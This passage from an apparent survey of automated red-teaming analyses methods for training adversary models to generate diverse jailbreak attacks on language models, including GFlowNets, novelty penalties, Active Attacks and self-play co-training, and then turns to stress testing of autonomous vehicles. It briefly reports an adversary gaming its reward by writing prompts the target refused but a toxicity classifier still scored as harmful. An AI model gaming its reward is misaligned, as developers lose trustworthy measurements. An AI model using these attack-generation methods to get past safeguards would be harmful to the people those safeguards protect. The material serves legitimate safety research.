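The formula gives the optimal distribution under an entropy bonus when the success rate is replaced by its logarithm, since $e^{(\log q)/T}=q^{1/T}$. The logarithm matters for attacks that never work. An ordinary entropy bonus of weight 0.1 gives a family of such attacks a sampling weight of $e^0=1$, not far below D's 1.6, while proportional sampling gives it a sampling weight of zero.

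These shares also assume that the four families are the same size. A family's share is proportional to the total reward of all the attacks in it, so D would match A if it had 12 times as many attacks. This is a problem with language models because there are vastly more meaningless strings than sentences. If the judge gives gibberish even a small score, most of the sampled attacks will be gibberish.

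### Trajectory balance

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to sample objects in proportion to their reward. The name comes from picturing the total reward as water that flows in at the start and splits at every choice, so that each finished object receives an amount equal to its reward. Researchers introduced GFlowNets in 2021 and have used them to design molecules and biological sequences.

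For a text written token by token, the usual training loss is *trajectory balance*:

$$\mathcal L(x;\theta)=\left(\log\frac{Z_\theta\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1})}{R(x)}\right)^2.$$

Here $x$ is an attack with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and $x_0$ marks the start of the text. The adversary, with parameters $\theta$, gives each token the probability $p_\theta$, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole attack. $R(x)$ is the attack's reward, which must be positive. $Z_\theta$ is a single learned number that estimates the total reward of all possible attacks. If the loss is zero for every attack, each attack has probability $R(x)/Z_\theta$.

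After ten updates, the success-only adversary drew A 80% of the time and B 13%. With $Z=1.45$, the logarithm is $\log(1.45\times0.8/0.6)=0.66$ for A and −0.98 for B. Trajectory balance therefore makes A less likely and B more likely, even though A succeeds more often.

The loss also applies to any text, regardless of which model generated it. A GFlowNet can therefore keep learning from a successful attack that it no longer generates, unlike an adversary trained with policy gradients.

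### A second stage

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, applied this loss to attacks on language models. (They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who studied mathematics solutions.) Their reward combines harmfulness with fluency:

$$R(x)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_y\left[\log s(x,y)\right]\right)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

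The judge gives reply $y$ a probability $s(x,y)$ of being toxic, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the starting model would write the attack $x$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the temperatures for the toxicity score and for $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, respectively. In the experiments, $\beta=0.1$, which raises the toxicity score to the tenth power, and $\gamma=1$. The program averages over five replies.

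The adversary was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, first tuned on 3,003 known attacks. About half of the attacks in each update were new, some of them sampled with extra randomness. The rest came from a store of earlier attacks, so the model kept training on old discoveries.

This worked well against GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, but success dropped sharply against targets with safety training. Lee and colleagues suggest that successes had become too rare to learn from. They also found the two temperatures hard to balance. In one example, two attacks have almost the same toxicity score, but the starting model gives them log-probabilities of −83 and −26. Exact proportional sampling would draw the second more than $10^{24}$ times as often as the first, largely because longer texts are less probable under any language model.

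So they added a second stage, which discards the trained adversary but keeps the attacks from the first stage that score above 0.7 for toxicity and above −100 for log-probability. A fresh copy of the starting model then learns to imitate these attacks, all with equal weight. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first. It made the results much less sensitive to $\beta$, whereas attacks from the GFlowNet alone were less varied or less successful at most settings of $\beta$. However, the final adversary no longer samples in proportion to reward, since an attack scoring 0.71 for toxicity counts as much in training as one scoring 0.99.

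In the transfer test, adversaries trained against Gemma-2b-it each wrote 1,024 attacks, which the researchers also tried on ten other models. The table gives success rates on the original target and three of the others:

| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting with known attacks | 18% or 27% | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| Success and KL penalty | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
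| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

(The paper gives two figures for prompting on Gemma-2b-it.) The adversary trained for success wrote almost the same prompt every time and failed completely on nine of the ten other models. The two-stage adversary's success rate on those ten models ranged from 23% to 77%. In a separate test, 65% of the attacks from an adversary trained against Llama-2-7b-chat worked on GPT-4o.

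The second stage clearly matters, because without it the GFlowNet did worse than simple prompting on nine of the ten other models. The GFlowNet's own contribution to the combination is less clear. When Lee and colleagues tried to collect attacks with novelty rewards instead, none passed the thresholds, so the second stage had nothing to imitate. They didn't try the easier alternative of sampling repeatedly from the starting model, which already succeeded about 4% of the time on Gemma-2b-it by the lower of two reported figures. The first stage generates roughly 320,000 new attacks, and the starting model could have found thousands of successes in that many attempts.

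Proportional sampling doesn't protect against a bad judge either. With a hate-speech classifier as the judge, the adversary learned to write prompts that Llama-2-7b-chat refused but the classifier still scored as toxic.

Lee and colleagues then trained copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse the attacks from each method. The copy trained on two-stage attacks failed on 4% of new two-stage attacks, while copies trained on other methods' attacks failed on 81% to 92%. The prompted attacks are a fairer test because they came from a method other than the two-stage one. They succeeded 1.7% of the time against the copy trained on two-stage attacks and 15% of the time against the copy trained on prompted attacks.

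Part of this gain may come from the attacks' success rather than their variety, because a target learns little from attacks that it already refuses. But success alone wasn't enough, since training on the repetitive adversary's attacks, which had worked 98% of the time, still left 17% of the prompted attacks working.

### Why the plain GFlowNet collapses

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, give the strongest recent evidence on training. Their adversary and target were both 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. They grouped the successful attacks out of 1,024 by embedding similarity and counted the groups, averaging over three runs:

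| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning on success | 92% | 3 |
| The same, with novelty rewards | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 94% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1, not retrained for this target | 7% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The plain GFlowNet collapsed almost as badly as the reward maximisers, although its ideal distribution is varied. Kwon and colleagues blame the learned estimate of $Z$ and noise in the judge's scores. If $Z$ is wrong, every update pushes towards the wrong probabilities. Their loss avoids $Z$ by comparing two attacks, $x$ and $x'$:

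$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x')}-\log\frac{R(x)}{R(x')}\right)^2.$$

An attack with twice the reward should be twice as probable, whatever the total. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise. To keep the attacks readable, it averages the log-probabilities of an attack's seven least likely tokens and penalises the attack if the average falls below a threshold. These counts of distinct attacks separate the effects of the loss and the fluency rule:

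| Fluency rule | Learned $Z$ | Pairwise loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on the whole text | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

With no fluency rule, both versions learned to write gibberish. Replacing the multiplication with a threshold helped far more than changing the loss. This fits the $10^{24}$ example, since a threshold stops penalising an attack once it is fluent enough. Lee and colleagues' second stage also uses a threshold, but Kwon and colleagues' baseline appears to leave that stage out. The gap between 18 and 134 therefore probably overstates the improvement over the full earlier method.

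Removing $Z$ doesn't require the pairwise form. Replacing $\log Z$ with a mean or median over the batch gave 106 and 110 distinct attacks, respectively, about the same as the 108 from the pairwise loss. Ignoring the noisy pairs, which does require the pairwise form, raised the count to 121.

Stable-GFlowNet's advantage in variety also depends on the measure. Under two other grouping methods, its attacks still fell into more than four times as many groups as those of the plain GFlowNet. But their average embedding distance was 0.48, compared with 0.80 for Jailbreak-R1, so they covered many separate points within a fairly narrow area of the embedding space.

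### Attacks the adversary never draws

*DiveR-CT* objects that proportional training depends on a set of known attacks and gives the adversary no incentive to look for new kinds. It calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the adversary must find a region before it can learn that region's reward.

Dependence on known attacks is not unique to GFlowNets. Lee and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning adversaries the same known attacks to start from, and the one with novelty rewards still found nothing against Gemma-2b-it. The choice of known attacks seems to matter. Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, removed near-duplicates from Lee and colleagues' collection and added 600 attacks of their own, which improved results in both English and Turkish.

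Ozcam and colleagues' main result is weaker evidence for the method. Both stages together raised success from 8% to 79% and lowered the average similarity between attacks from 0.62 to 0.54. But they compared this only with the starting model, used small models and reported no repeated runs, so the result doesn't show that proportional sampling in particular caused the gain.

The four-family example supports the other half of the objection. Suppose the adversary draws A, B and C in the right ratio, 43%, 36% and 21%, and almost never draws D. If $Z$ has settled at 1.4, the loss for A is $\left(\log(1.4\times0.43/0.6)\right)^2$, which is zero apart from rounding, and the same holds for B and C. Training looks finished, and nothing pushes the adversary towards D. If D has a probability of one in a million and finally comes up, its loss is about 110, which pushes the adversary very strongly towards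 it. So the loss trains the adversary to repeat a discovery but doesn't make it look for one, and the same is true of the pairwise loss.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a general result that makes the condition explicit. Let $p$ be the adversary's distribution, $p^*$ the proportional one and $\bar{\mathcal L}$ the average trajectory-balance loss on the training samples. Then

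$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)\le c\sqrt{\kappa\,\bar{\mathcal L}}.$$

The factor $c$ is the total mismatch between the two distributions and is at most 2. The factor $\kappa$ is the largest ratio, over all attacks, of an attack's share of that mismatch to its share of the training samples. If training never samples D, $\kappa$ is infinite and a small loss provides no guarantee.

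*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) tests how long a GFlowNet can take to find a missing region, using a chain of 100 states. At each state the sampler either stops or moves one step along. The reward is 101 for stopping at either end and 1 for stopping anywhere else, so a correct sampler would stop at each end about a third of the time. Trained with trajectory balance on its own samples, the GFlowNet needed about 190,000 attempts to discover the far end, and it still hadn't converged after 200,000. Adding ordinary randomness to the sampling didn't solve the problem.

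This confirms the objection, except that training reached the far end much sooner than an untrained sampler would. An untrained sampler that stops half the time would need around $10^{30}$ attempts. Training was probably faster because the states in between also earn a little reward, so the sampler had to learn to visit them too. In a search for attacks, partly successful attacks might lead to new regions in the same way, but not to a region surrounded by attacks that earn nothing.

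Malek and colleagues add a second sampler, whose reward is the ordinary reward plus the first sampler's loss. It therefore samples more where the first sampler has learned badly, and the first sampler trains on those samples. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) uses a similar helper, which favours high-reward regions that the main sampler draws from too rarely. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several samplers in sequence, each on the reward that the earlier ones haven't captured. Active Attacks (2025), a method for language models, gets a related effect by retraining the target.

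Another remedy is to divide the space in advance and give each part its own sampler. In *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026) report that single GFlowNets often fail even on simple distributions with several peaks, and that separate samplers find the peaks faster with almost no extra overhead. But someone has to choose the function that divides the space, much as the designer of an archive has to choose its features.

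These remedies have mostly been tested on grids, molecules and short sequences. For attacks on language models, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, tried the simpler remedy of searching more. Many copies of the adversary write attacks in parallel and put them in a shared store, from which one trainer learns. On Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 task, going from 4 processors to 64 raised success from 94.5% to 97.6% and the average distance between attacks from 0.42 to 0.49. The original single-processor GFlowNet took about four times as long as the largest of these runs but reached a distance of 0.65. The parallel copies are not directed to search different regions, but Bartoldson and colleagues suggest assigning them separate ones as future work.

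## Removing the reward from failures already found

Proportional sampling changes how an adversary responds to rewards, but an attack from A still gets the same reward however many the adversary has already found. Other methods remove the reward for failures already found. Some change the reward directly, some penalise the adversary for writing what other adversaries already write, and some retrain the target so that known attacks no longer work.

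In the four-family example, once A earns no reward, B is the best remaining choice, followed by C and then D. Even D's 5% is worth pursuing when nothing else earns a reward. A novelty reward can also lead the adversary to D, but only if its weight is high enough.

### Blocking the reward

*Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) describes *Defender*, a technique that blocks the reward for prompts the adversary has already discovered. Despite its name, Defender doesn't change the target. The paper reports that the technique made the attacks of existing reinforcement-learning methods more effective and more varied.

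How much a block like this helps depends on which attacks count as already found. If only exact copies count, the adversary can change one word and collect the reward again. Counting similar attacks too requires a measure of similarity, which the adversary can exploit, as it can with a novelty reward.

Removing the reward can also come too late. Suppose an adversary trained with GRPO already draws 98% of its attacks from family A and 2% from family B when attacks from A stop being rewarded. Only 1% of its attacks are now rewarded, so about 85% of its groups of 16 contain no success, and it learns nothing from them. If it restarted from an even spread over the four families, 98% of its groups would contain at least one success. Removing the reward may therefore work much better if the adversary is also restarted.

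### Competing with other adversaries

The same researchers' other technique, *Teamplay*, trains two adversaries side by side and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward. Each adversary gets more reward for attacks that the other is unlikely to write. In the example, one might settle on A and the other on B. But the divergence doesn't reward variety within either adversary, so this pair would have little reason to try C or D.

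In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead train adversaries, called investigators, one after another, and each new one competes with all the earlier ones. Each investigator receives a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt to produce it. It first learns from ordinary conversations to guess the prompt that led to a reply. It then trains on pairs of its own prompts, learning to prefer the one more likely to produce the wanted reply. This second step tends to make an investigator rely on one strategy, such as asking the target to repeat the wanted text.

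From the second round on, the reward for a prompt $x$ aimed at a reply $y$ is

$$r_i(x)=\log p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)-\lambda\log\bar p_{i-1}(x\mid y),$$

where $\bar p_{i-1}$ is a weighted average of the investigators from earlier rounds. A prompt that they would probably have written loses reward, and every round starts again from the model that learned to guess prompts.

The penalty comes from the *Frank–Wolfe* method, which optimises a complicated objective by repeatedly solving a simpler approximation of it. Here the objective includes an entropy bonus for the whole collection of investigators. The derivative of $-p\log p$ is $-\log p-1$, so a new investigator adds most to the collection's entropy by writing prompts to which the earlier ones give a low probability, and the second term of the reward is higher for such prompts.

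To see this in the four-family example, use the success rate as the first term, set $\lambda=0.2$, and suppose each round's adversary puts 97% of its attacks in its best family and 1% in each of the others. The first round chooses A. The rewards in the next three rounds are:

| Round | A | B | C | D | Best family |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 0.97 | B |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 0.97 | C |
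| 4 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.97 | D |

By round 5, the search has used all four families equally, and A has the highest reward again. With $\lambda=0.1$, the search would return to A as early as round 4, so the weight still matters.

The penalty works poorly if an earlier investigator has collapsed. A collapsed investigator gives one exact wording a high probability and nearly everything else, including light rewordings, a tiny one. A rewording with a log-probability of −20 therefore incurs almost no penalty. Li and colleagues found that penalties based on collapsed investigators were ineffective, so they used a copy from the second of each round's 15 training iterations. This earlier copy tended to use a similar strategy with more varied wording.

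Li and colleagues tested four rounds on 50 harmful requests, with Llama-3.1 8B as the target. Using the most promising of 25 prompts for each request, the investigator models succeeded on 98%, 88%, 80% and 86% of the requests in rounds one to four. The later rounds found other strategies that worked nearly as well. On a test that tried to make the target repeat common misconceptions, three rounds each succeeded on 84% or 85% of the questions within 25 attempts. Pooling their attempts raised this to 93%, which suggests that different strategies work on different questions. But the pool contained 75 attempts per question, and Li and colleagues don't report how well a single round would do with 75.

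### Retraining the target and starting again

The methods above need to recognise an old attack. Retraining the target avoids this, because an attack that no longer works earns nothing, however the adversary words it. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, built a search around this idea. They divide the training of a GFlowNet adversary into five rounds of 1,000 updates. After each of the first four rounds, the program does the following:

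1. It takes all the successful attacks collected since the search began.
2. It asks the target to write refusals to them and trains the target on these refusals for 200 steps.
3. It resets the adversary to its starting weights and clears the adversary's working store of attacks.

At the end, a fresh adversary learns to imitate the successful attacks from all five rounds. The rounds are meant to progress from easy failures to hard ones, because each adversary can converge on whatever is easiest to find and the retraining then removes the reward for it.

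The retraining added 1 hour 18 minutes (5.8%) to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes. It takes little time because the program doesn't need to generate and score new attacks during this step. All the reinforcement-learning methods queried for rewards the same number of times.

To compare methods, Yun and colleagues trained copies of each target to refuse 1,024 attacks from one method and then tested them against every method. The adversary had 1.5 billion parameters, and the four targets had between 1.5 and 7 billion. This table shows the share of attacks that still worked, averaged over the four targets and three runs:

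| Target trained to refuse attacks from | Success-only attacks | Novelty-reward attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No method | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| Success-only training | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Novelty rewards | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The abstract describes a gain of more than 400 times, from 0.07% to 31.28%, but these figures come from different attacks on differently trained versions of the smallest target. GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time on the version trained with Active Attacks, and Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on the version trained with GFlowNet attacks. The ratio therefore combines a stronger attack with a stronger defence, and it is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero.

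The first two columns are a more neutral test of the last two rows, because the attacks come from other methods. Training on Active Attacks lowered the remaining failures from 7% to 0% and from 16% to 0.7%. The 16% is unstable, though, because it comes almost entirely from two of the twelve runs. Nearly every novelty-reward attack worked in those two runs, and almost none did in the others. The adversary in each run was probably so narrow that the target had learned to refuse either all of its attacks or none.

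The attacks became more varied each round, levelling off after five rounds. Yun and colleagues measured variety by sorting the attacks into hazard categories such as privacy and hate, after finding that attacks with a high embedding distance could all belong to one category. The result is better evidence of varied topics than of varied strategies. The attacks were at most 20 tokens long, and the published examples are mostly direct questions.

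The experiments also don't measure the effects of the reset and the retraining separately. A reset alone should do little, because a fresh adversary facing the same target would probably find A again. Retraining alone might leave a converged adversary with too few successes to learn from, as in the calculation above. Both therefore seem necessary, but nobody has tested this.

### Training both sides continuously

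Co-training also retrains the target, but the adversary continues training from its current state. An early version for large language models is *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). In each round, the adversary writes variations on its earlier successes, and a reward model scores the target's replies. The adversary then trains on its successful attacks, and the target trains on its replies that are both safe and helpful. Both models started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, and people wrote about 2,400 prompts to seed the process and test the result.

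The share of the adversary's new attacks that worked was 30%, 32%, 20% and 10% over four rounds. Ge and colleagues then stopped because too few attacks had succeeded to train another round. On a fixed set of human-written prompts, the target's failure rate fell from 31% to 4.8% when scored by the reward model that had guided training, and from 17% to 8% when judged by people. The target had clearly improved, but an adversary that only varies its old successes may also run out of attacks while other kinds of failure remain. Ge and colleagues suggest that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop.

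*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Self-RedTeam*, a method in which the adversary and the target both adapt continuously. One model plays both roles, rewriting a request as the adversary and answering it as the target. In each role it first reasons in text that the other role can't see. Some of the requests are harmless, and the adversary also wins if the target refuses one of those, so the target can't succeed by refusing everything.

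Liu and colleagues compared this with an adversary trained against a fixed target. The fixed-target adversary used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play adversary used no tactic in more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 with the fixed target and 4.6 with self-play. Variety declined steadily during training against the fixed target but stayed high with self-play.

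This is the strongest evidence that an improving target can keep an adversary from converging. However, self-play without the hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so an improving target wasn't enough. The self-play adversary also became less successful as the target improved, while the other adversary stayed highly successful. This matters because variety usually fell as success rose in Tava's runs. Comparing the adversaries at equal success rates would be fairer, but the target's improvement makes that hard to arrange.

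Liu and colleagues also prove that if the two roles reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the reward model rates the target's reply to every prompt as safe. The proof assumes that a refusal earns zero, so the target can guarantee itself at least zero by always refusing. If some prompt got an unsafe reply, with a negative reward, the adversary would gain by sending only that prompt, so the two roles wouldn't be at equilibrium.

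But training can stop changing without reaching an equilibrium. If the target has learned to resist A, B and C and the adversary never samples D, both rewards stay steady, much like the loss of a GFlowNet that never samples D. The adversary would still gain by switching to D, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into a different problem with *AdvGRPO*, which updates each side for ten steps at a time. When both sides started untrained, the target soon dominated, because refusing weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. They therefore trained the adversary alone before co-training. With a 14-billion-parameter adversary, co-training lowered a 7-billion-parameter target's failure rate on HarmBench, a standard benchmark, from 19% to 5%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that differ more from the training attacks, the rate fell only from 39% to 24%.

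They suggest that the adversary's narrow range may explain the weaker result on DAN. By the end, it framed requests in only a few ways, mostly as fiction. They selected the version of the target from when the attack reward first levelled off, because further training risked fitting the target to a narrow set of attacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried the two entropy remedies mentioned earlier. The adaptive bonus raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered success from 84% to 73%, and the other method changed neither by much. These results all come from adversaries trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, so they don't measure how much co-training slowed the narrowing. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies instead, but they haven't tested this in their system.

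### Going round in circles

Retraining can also undo earlier repairs. Suppose the developers train the target on A, so the adversary moves to B. They then train it on B, and this reopens A, because a model can lose old behaviour when it trains only on new examples. The adversary returns to A, and the next repair reopens B:

| | Original target | After training on A | After training on B | After training on A again |
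|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks from A that work | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Attacks from B that work | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The adversary has found only two kinds of failure and will never reach C or D. The search still looks productive, because the adversary has to change its attacks in every round and its success rate never falls below 50%.

*Replay* can prevent this by mixing attacks from all earlier rounds into the target's training. If A stays closed while the target trains on B, the adversary has to move to C and then D. Its success rate falls from 60% to 50%, 30% and 5%, so judged by success rate, the search that makes progress looks worse than the one that cycles. Yun and colleagues' method uses replay, since it retrains the target on every successful attack collected so far. MART trains the target on the current round's attacks, but the target's failure rate on the fixed test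 prompts kept falling, which is some evidence that old failures did not reopen on a large scale.

Replaying old successes to the adversary with their original rewards has the opposite effect, because the adversary learns to repeat attacks that no longer work. This is a good reason to clear the adversary's store of past attacks after each retraining, or at least to score them again.

A developer can detect cycling by running stored attacks from every earlier round against each new version of the target. In the table, the cycling is clear from A's success rate, which goes from 60% to 0% and back to 60%. It is hidden in the current success rate because each figure comes from a different pair of adversary and target.

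A frozen copy of the original target helps with the reverse test, which runs new attacks against an old target. Every round's adversary faces the same target, so a change in success reflects the adversary alone. The frozen copy also helps explain each new failure. If an attack works on the current target but not on the frozen copy, retraining probably created the weakness. If it works on both, retraining either missed the weakness or reopened it, and testing the attack on the versions in between can show which.

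The first row of Yun and colleagues' table is a test of this kind. On average, 89% of the final adversary's attacks worked on the original targets, so most exposed failures present from the start. But this adversary imitates attacks from all five rounds, including the first, which attacked the original target. Separate figures for each round would show whether the failures found later were also present in the original target. Neither Yun and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues report running each round's attacks against every version of the target.

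### Delaying convergence or preventing it

There is fairly good evidence that an improving target can delay convergence. Tava found that target updates delayed convergence but did not prevent it, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play kept attacks varied for a whole training run. It is unknown whether attacks would stay varied in a longer run or at a higher success rate.

The reward gives no reason to expect that the adversary will avoid concentrating on one family of failures. At best, retraining teaches the target to resist each family as soon as the adversary concentrates on it, until all four succeed equally often. Even then, if only success is rewarded, using all four earns no more than using one. If the adversary concentrates on A, the target learns to resist A and the adversary moves on, so the variety appears across rounds and not necessarily within any one of them.

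Variety across rounds may be enough for a developer who wants a list of failures, provided that the program keeps the attacks from every round. Yun and colleagues' method relies on this by letting five adversaries converge and pooling what they find. A developer who wants a single adversary checkpoint that can still produce many kinds of attack would have to add something else, such as a reward for rare strategies or a final stage of imitation.

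## Stress testing of vehicles and controllers in simulation

The searches described so far don't account for how often a failure would arise in ordinary use. That is reasonable for a chatbot, because anyone can deliberately send it any text. But most road users aren't trying to make a car crash, so an engineer testing the car's controller also wants to know which crashes are likely. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) is designed to find likely failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to test a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

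In AST, an attack is a sequence of disturbances, such as errors in a sensor reading or changes in a pedestrian's movement. The adversary chooses one disturbance at each time step, the simulator computes what happens next, and the target reacts. The judge is a fixed rule that checks for a collision.

### The most likely path to a crash

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, treat the search as a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. The simulated world has a state $s_t$ at each step, and the adversary's disturbance $a_t$ helps determine the next state. If $E$ is the set of states that count as failures, the adversary has to solve

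$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(a_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to } s_T\in E.$$

The reward has three parts:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if a failure occurs,}\\ -\alpha-\beta d & \text{if time runs out without one,}\\ \log P(a_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

The log-probabilities add up to the logarithm of the product above, so more likely sequences receive a higher reward. The constant $\alpha$ is large enough that even a very unlikely crash receives a higher reward than a run with no crash. The distance $d$ by which a run missed a crash is an optional part of the reward that helps guide the adversary early in training.

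*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car follows a hand-written rule that brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road. At each step, the adversary picks two components of acceleration for each pedestrian and four errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity. The model of ordinary behaviour is a Gaussian centred on zero, so pedestrians usually hold their course and sensors are usually right.

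The reward at each step is $-\log(1+M)$ instead of the exact log-probability, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average. Suppose the adversary turns a pedestrian towards the car with disturbances of $M=2$ for 20 steps, then lets the pedestrian walk on until the crash. The total reward is $-20\log 3$, or about −22. A gentler turn with $M=1$ over the same 20 steps would score about −14. A run that ends with the pedestrian 3 metres from the car scores −13,000, because the penalty for missing is $\alpha = 10{,}000$ plus $\beta = 1{,}000$ for each metre.

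This substitute doesn't always rank attacks by likelihood. One disturbance of $M=10$ receives a penalty of 2.4, while ten disturbances of $M=1$ receive a total penalty of 6.9. Under the Gaussian model, each disturbance lowers the log-probability by $M^2/2$, which is 50 for the single large disturbance and only 5 in total for the ten small ones. The search can therefore favour one violent disturbance over a far more likely series of ordinary ones.

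Koren and colleagues searched for collisions from three starting positions, using both a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and a tree search over sequences of disturbances. Both methods found collisions from every position, and the neural network's were more likely, as measured by the reward. The pedestrian was to blame in two of the three set-ups. The third revealed a real flaw in the car, which ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road. The pedestrian only had to keep walking to be hit, and the network found this collision with a total penalty of just 1.7.

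### Twenty-five versions of one crash

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried to fix two problems with AST. It tended to find crashes the car couldn't have avoided, and to find the same crash repeatedly.

One study examined how a search can repeat the same failure, using a simulation of two cars driving one behind the other towards a crossing with a pedestrian on each side. The lead car failed if it came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. With the ordinary reward, a tree search set to find 25 failures returned 25 of the same type. In each, the lead car stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

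Their remedy rewards a failure for following a different path from earlier ones. To compare two trajectories of different lengths, they cut each into $n$ consecutive segments and replace each segment by its centre. If $c_1^i$ and $c_2^i$ are the centres of the $i$-th segments, the *trajectory dissimilarity* is

$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left\|c_1^i-c_2^i\right\|.$$

For example, if one path has centres at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and another has them at $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, the gaps are 0, 1 and 2 metres, so the dissimilarity is 1 metre. The reward for reaching a failure, previously zero, becomes

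$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}D(\tau,\tau_i),$$

where $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_\mu$ are the best failures found so far, up to the number requested, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on novelty. With the same number of iterations, the results were:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With dissimilarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
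| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

This is a clear improvement, though the counts come from a single comparison. The search also ranks failures by total reward, which now includes dissimilarity, so part of the change may come from which failures it keeps. The formula measures where the vehicles and pedestrians went, not why the car failed. The adversary therefore still gets some novelty reward when a pedestrian walks into a stopped car at a different spot, which may be why 15 of the 25 failures were of the old type. Like the novelty rewards for text that average over earlier attacks, this one drops only slightly when the adversary repeats a failure that is far from most of the others.

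For the unavoidable crashes, Corso and colleagues used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. RSS calculates the distances that vehicles need to keep, both along the road and across it. With no reaction delay, as in this experiment, the safe distance behind a vehicle travelling the same way is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{v_1^2}{2b_1}-\frac{v_2^2}{2b_2}\right),$$

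where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, $b_1$ is the braking required of the rear vehicle, and $b_2$ is the hardest braking possible for the front one. At 11.1 metres per second and with required braking of 0.7 times gravity, a car needs about 9 metres to stop for something stationary. Once it is too close in both directions, it must respond properly, for example by braking hard enough. Its behaviour is improper at any step where it doesn't.

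The RSS reward counts a crash as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a chosen threshold. It also replaces the distance hint with that share. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues drew 1,000 attacks from each trained adversary. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in most crashes. With the RSS reward, every crash involved some improper behaviour, and in most crashes the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the steps. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

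The RSS term changes which crashes count, but it does not reward the adversary for finding a second kind of crash. Corso and colleagues left combining the RSS term with the dissimilarity reward to future work.

### Likelihood against novelty

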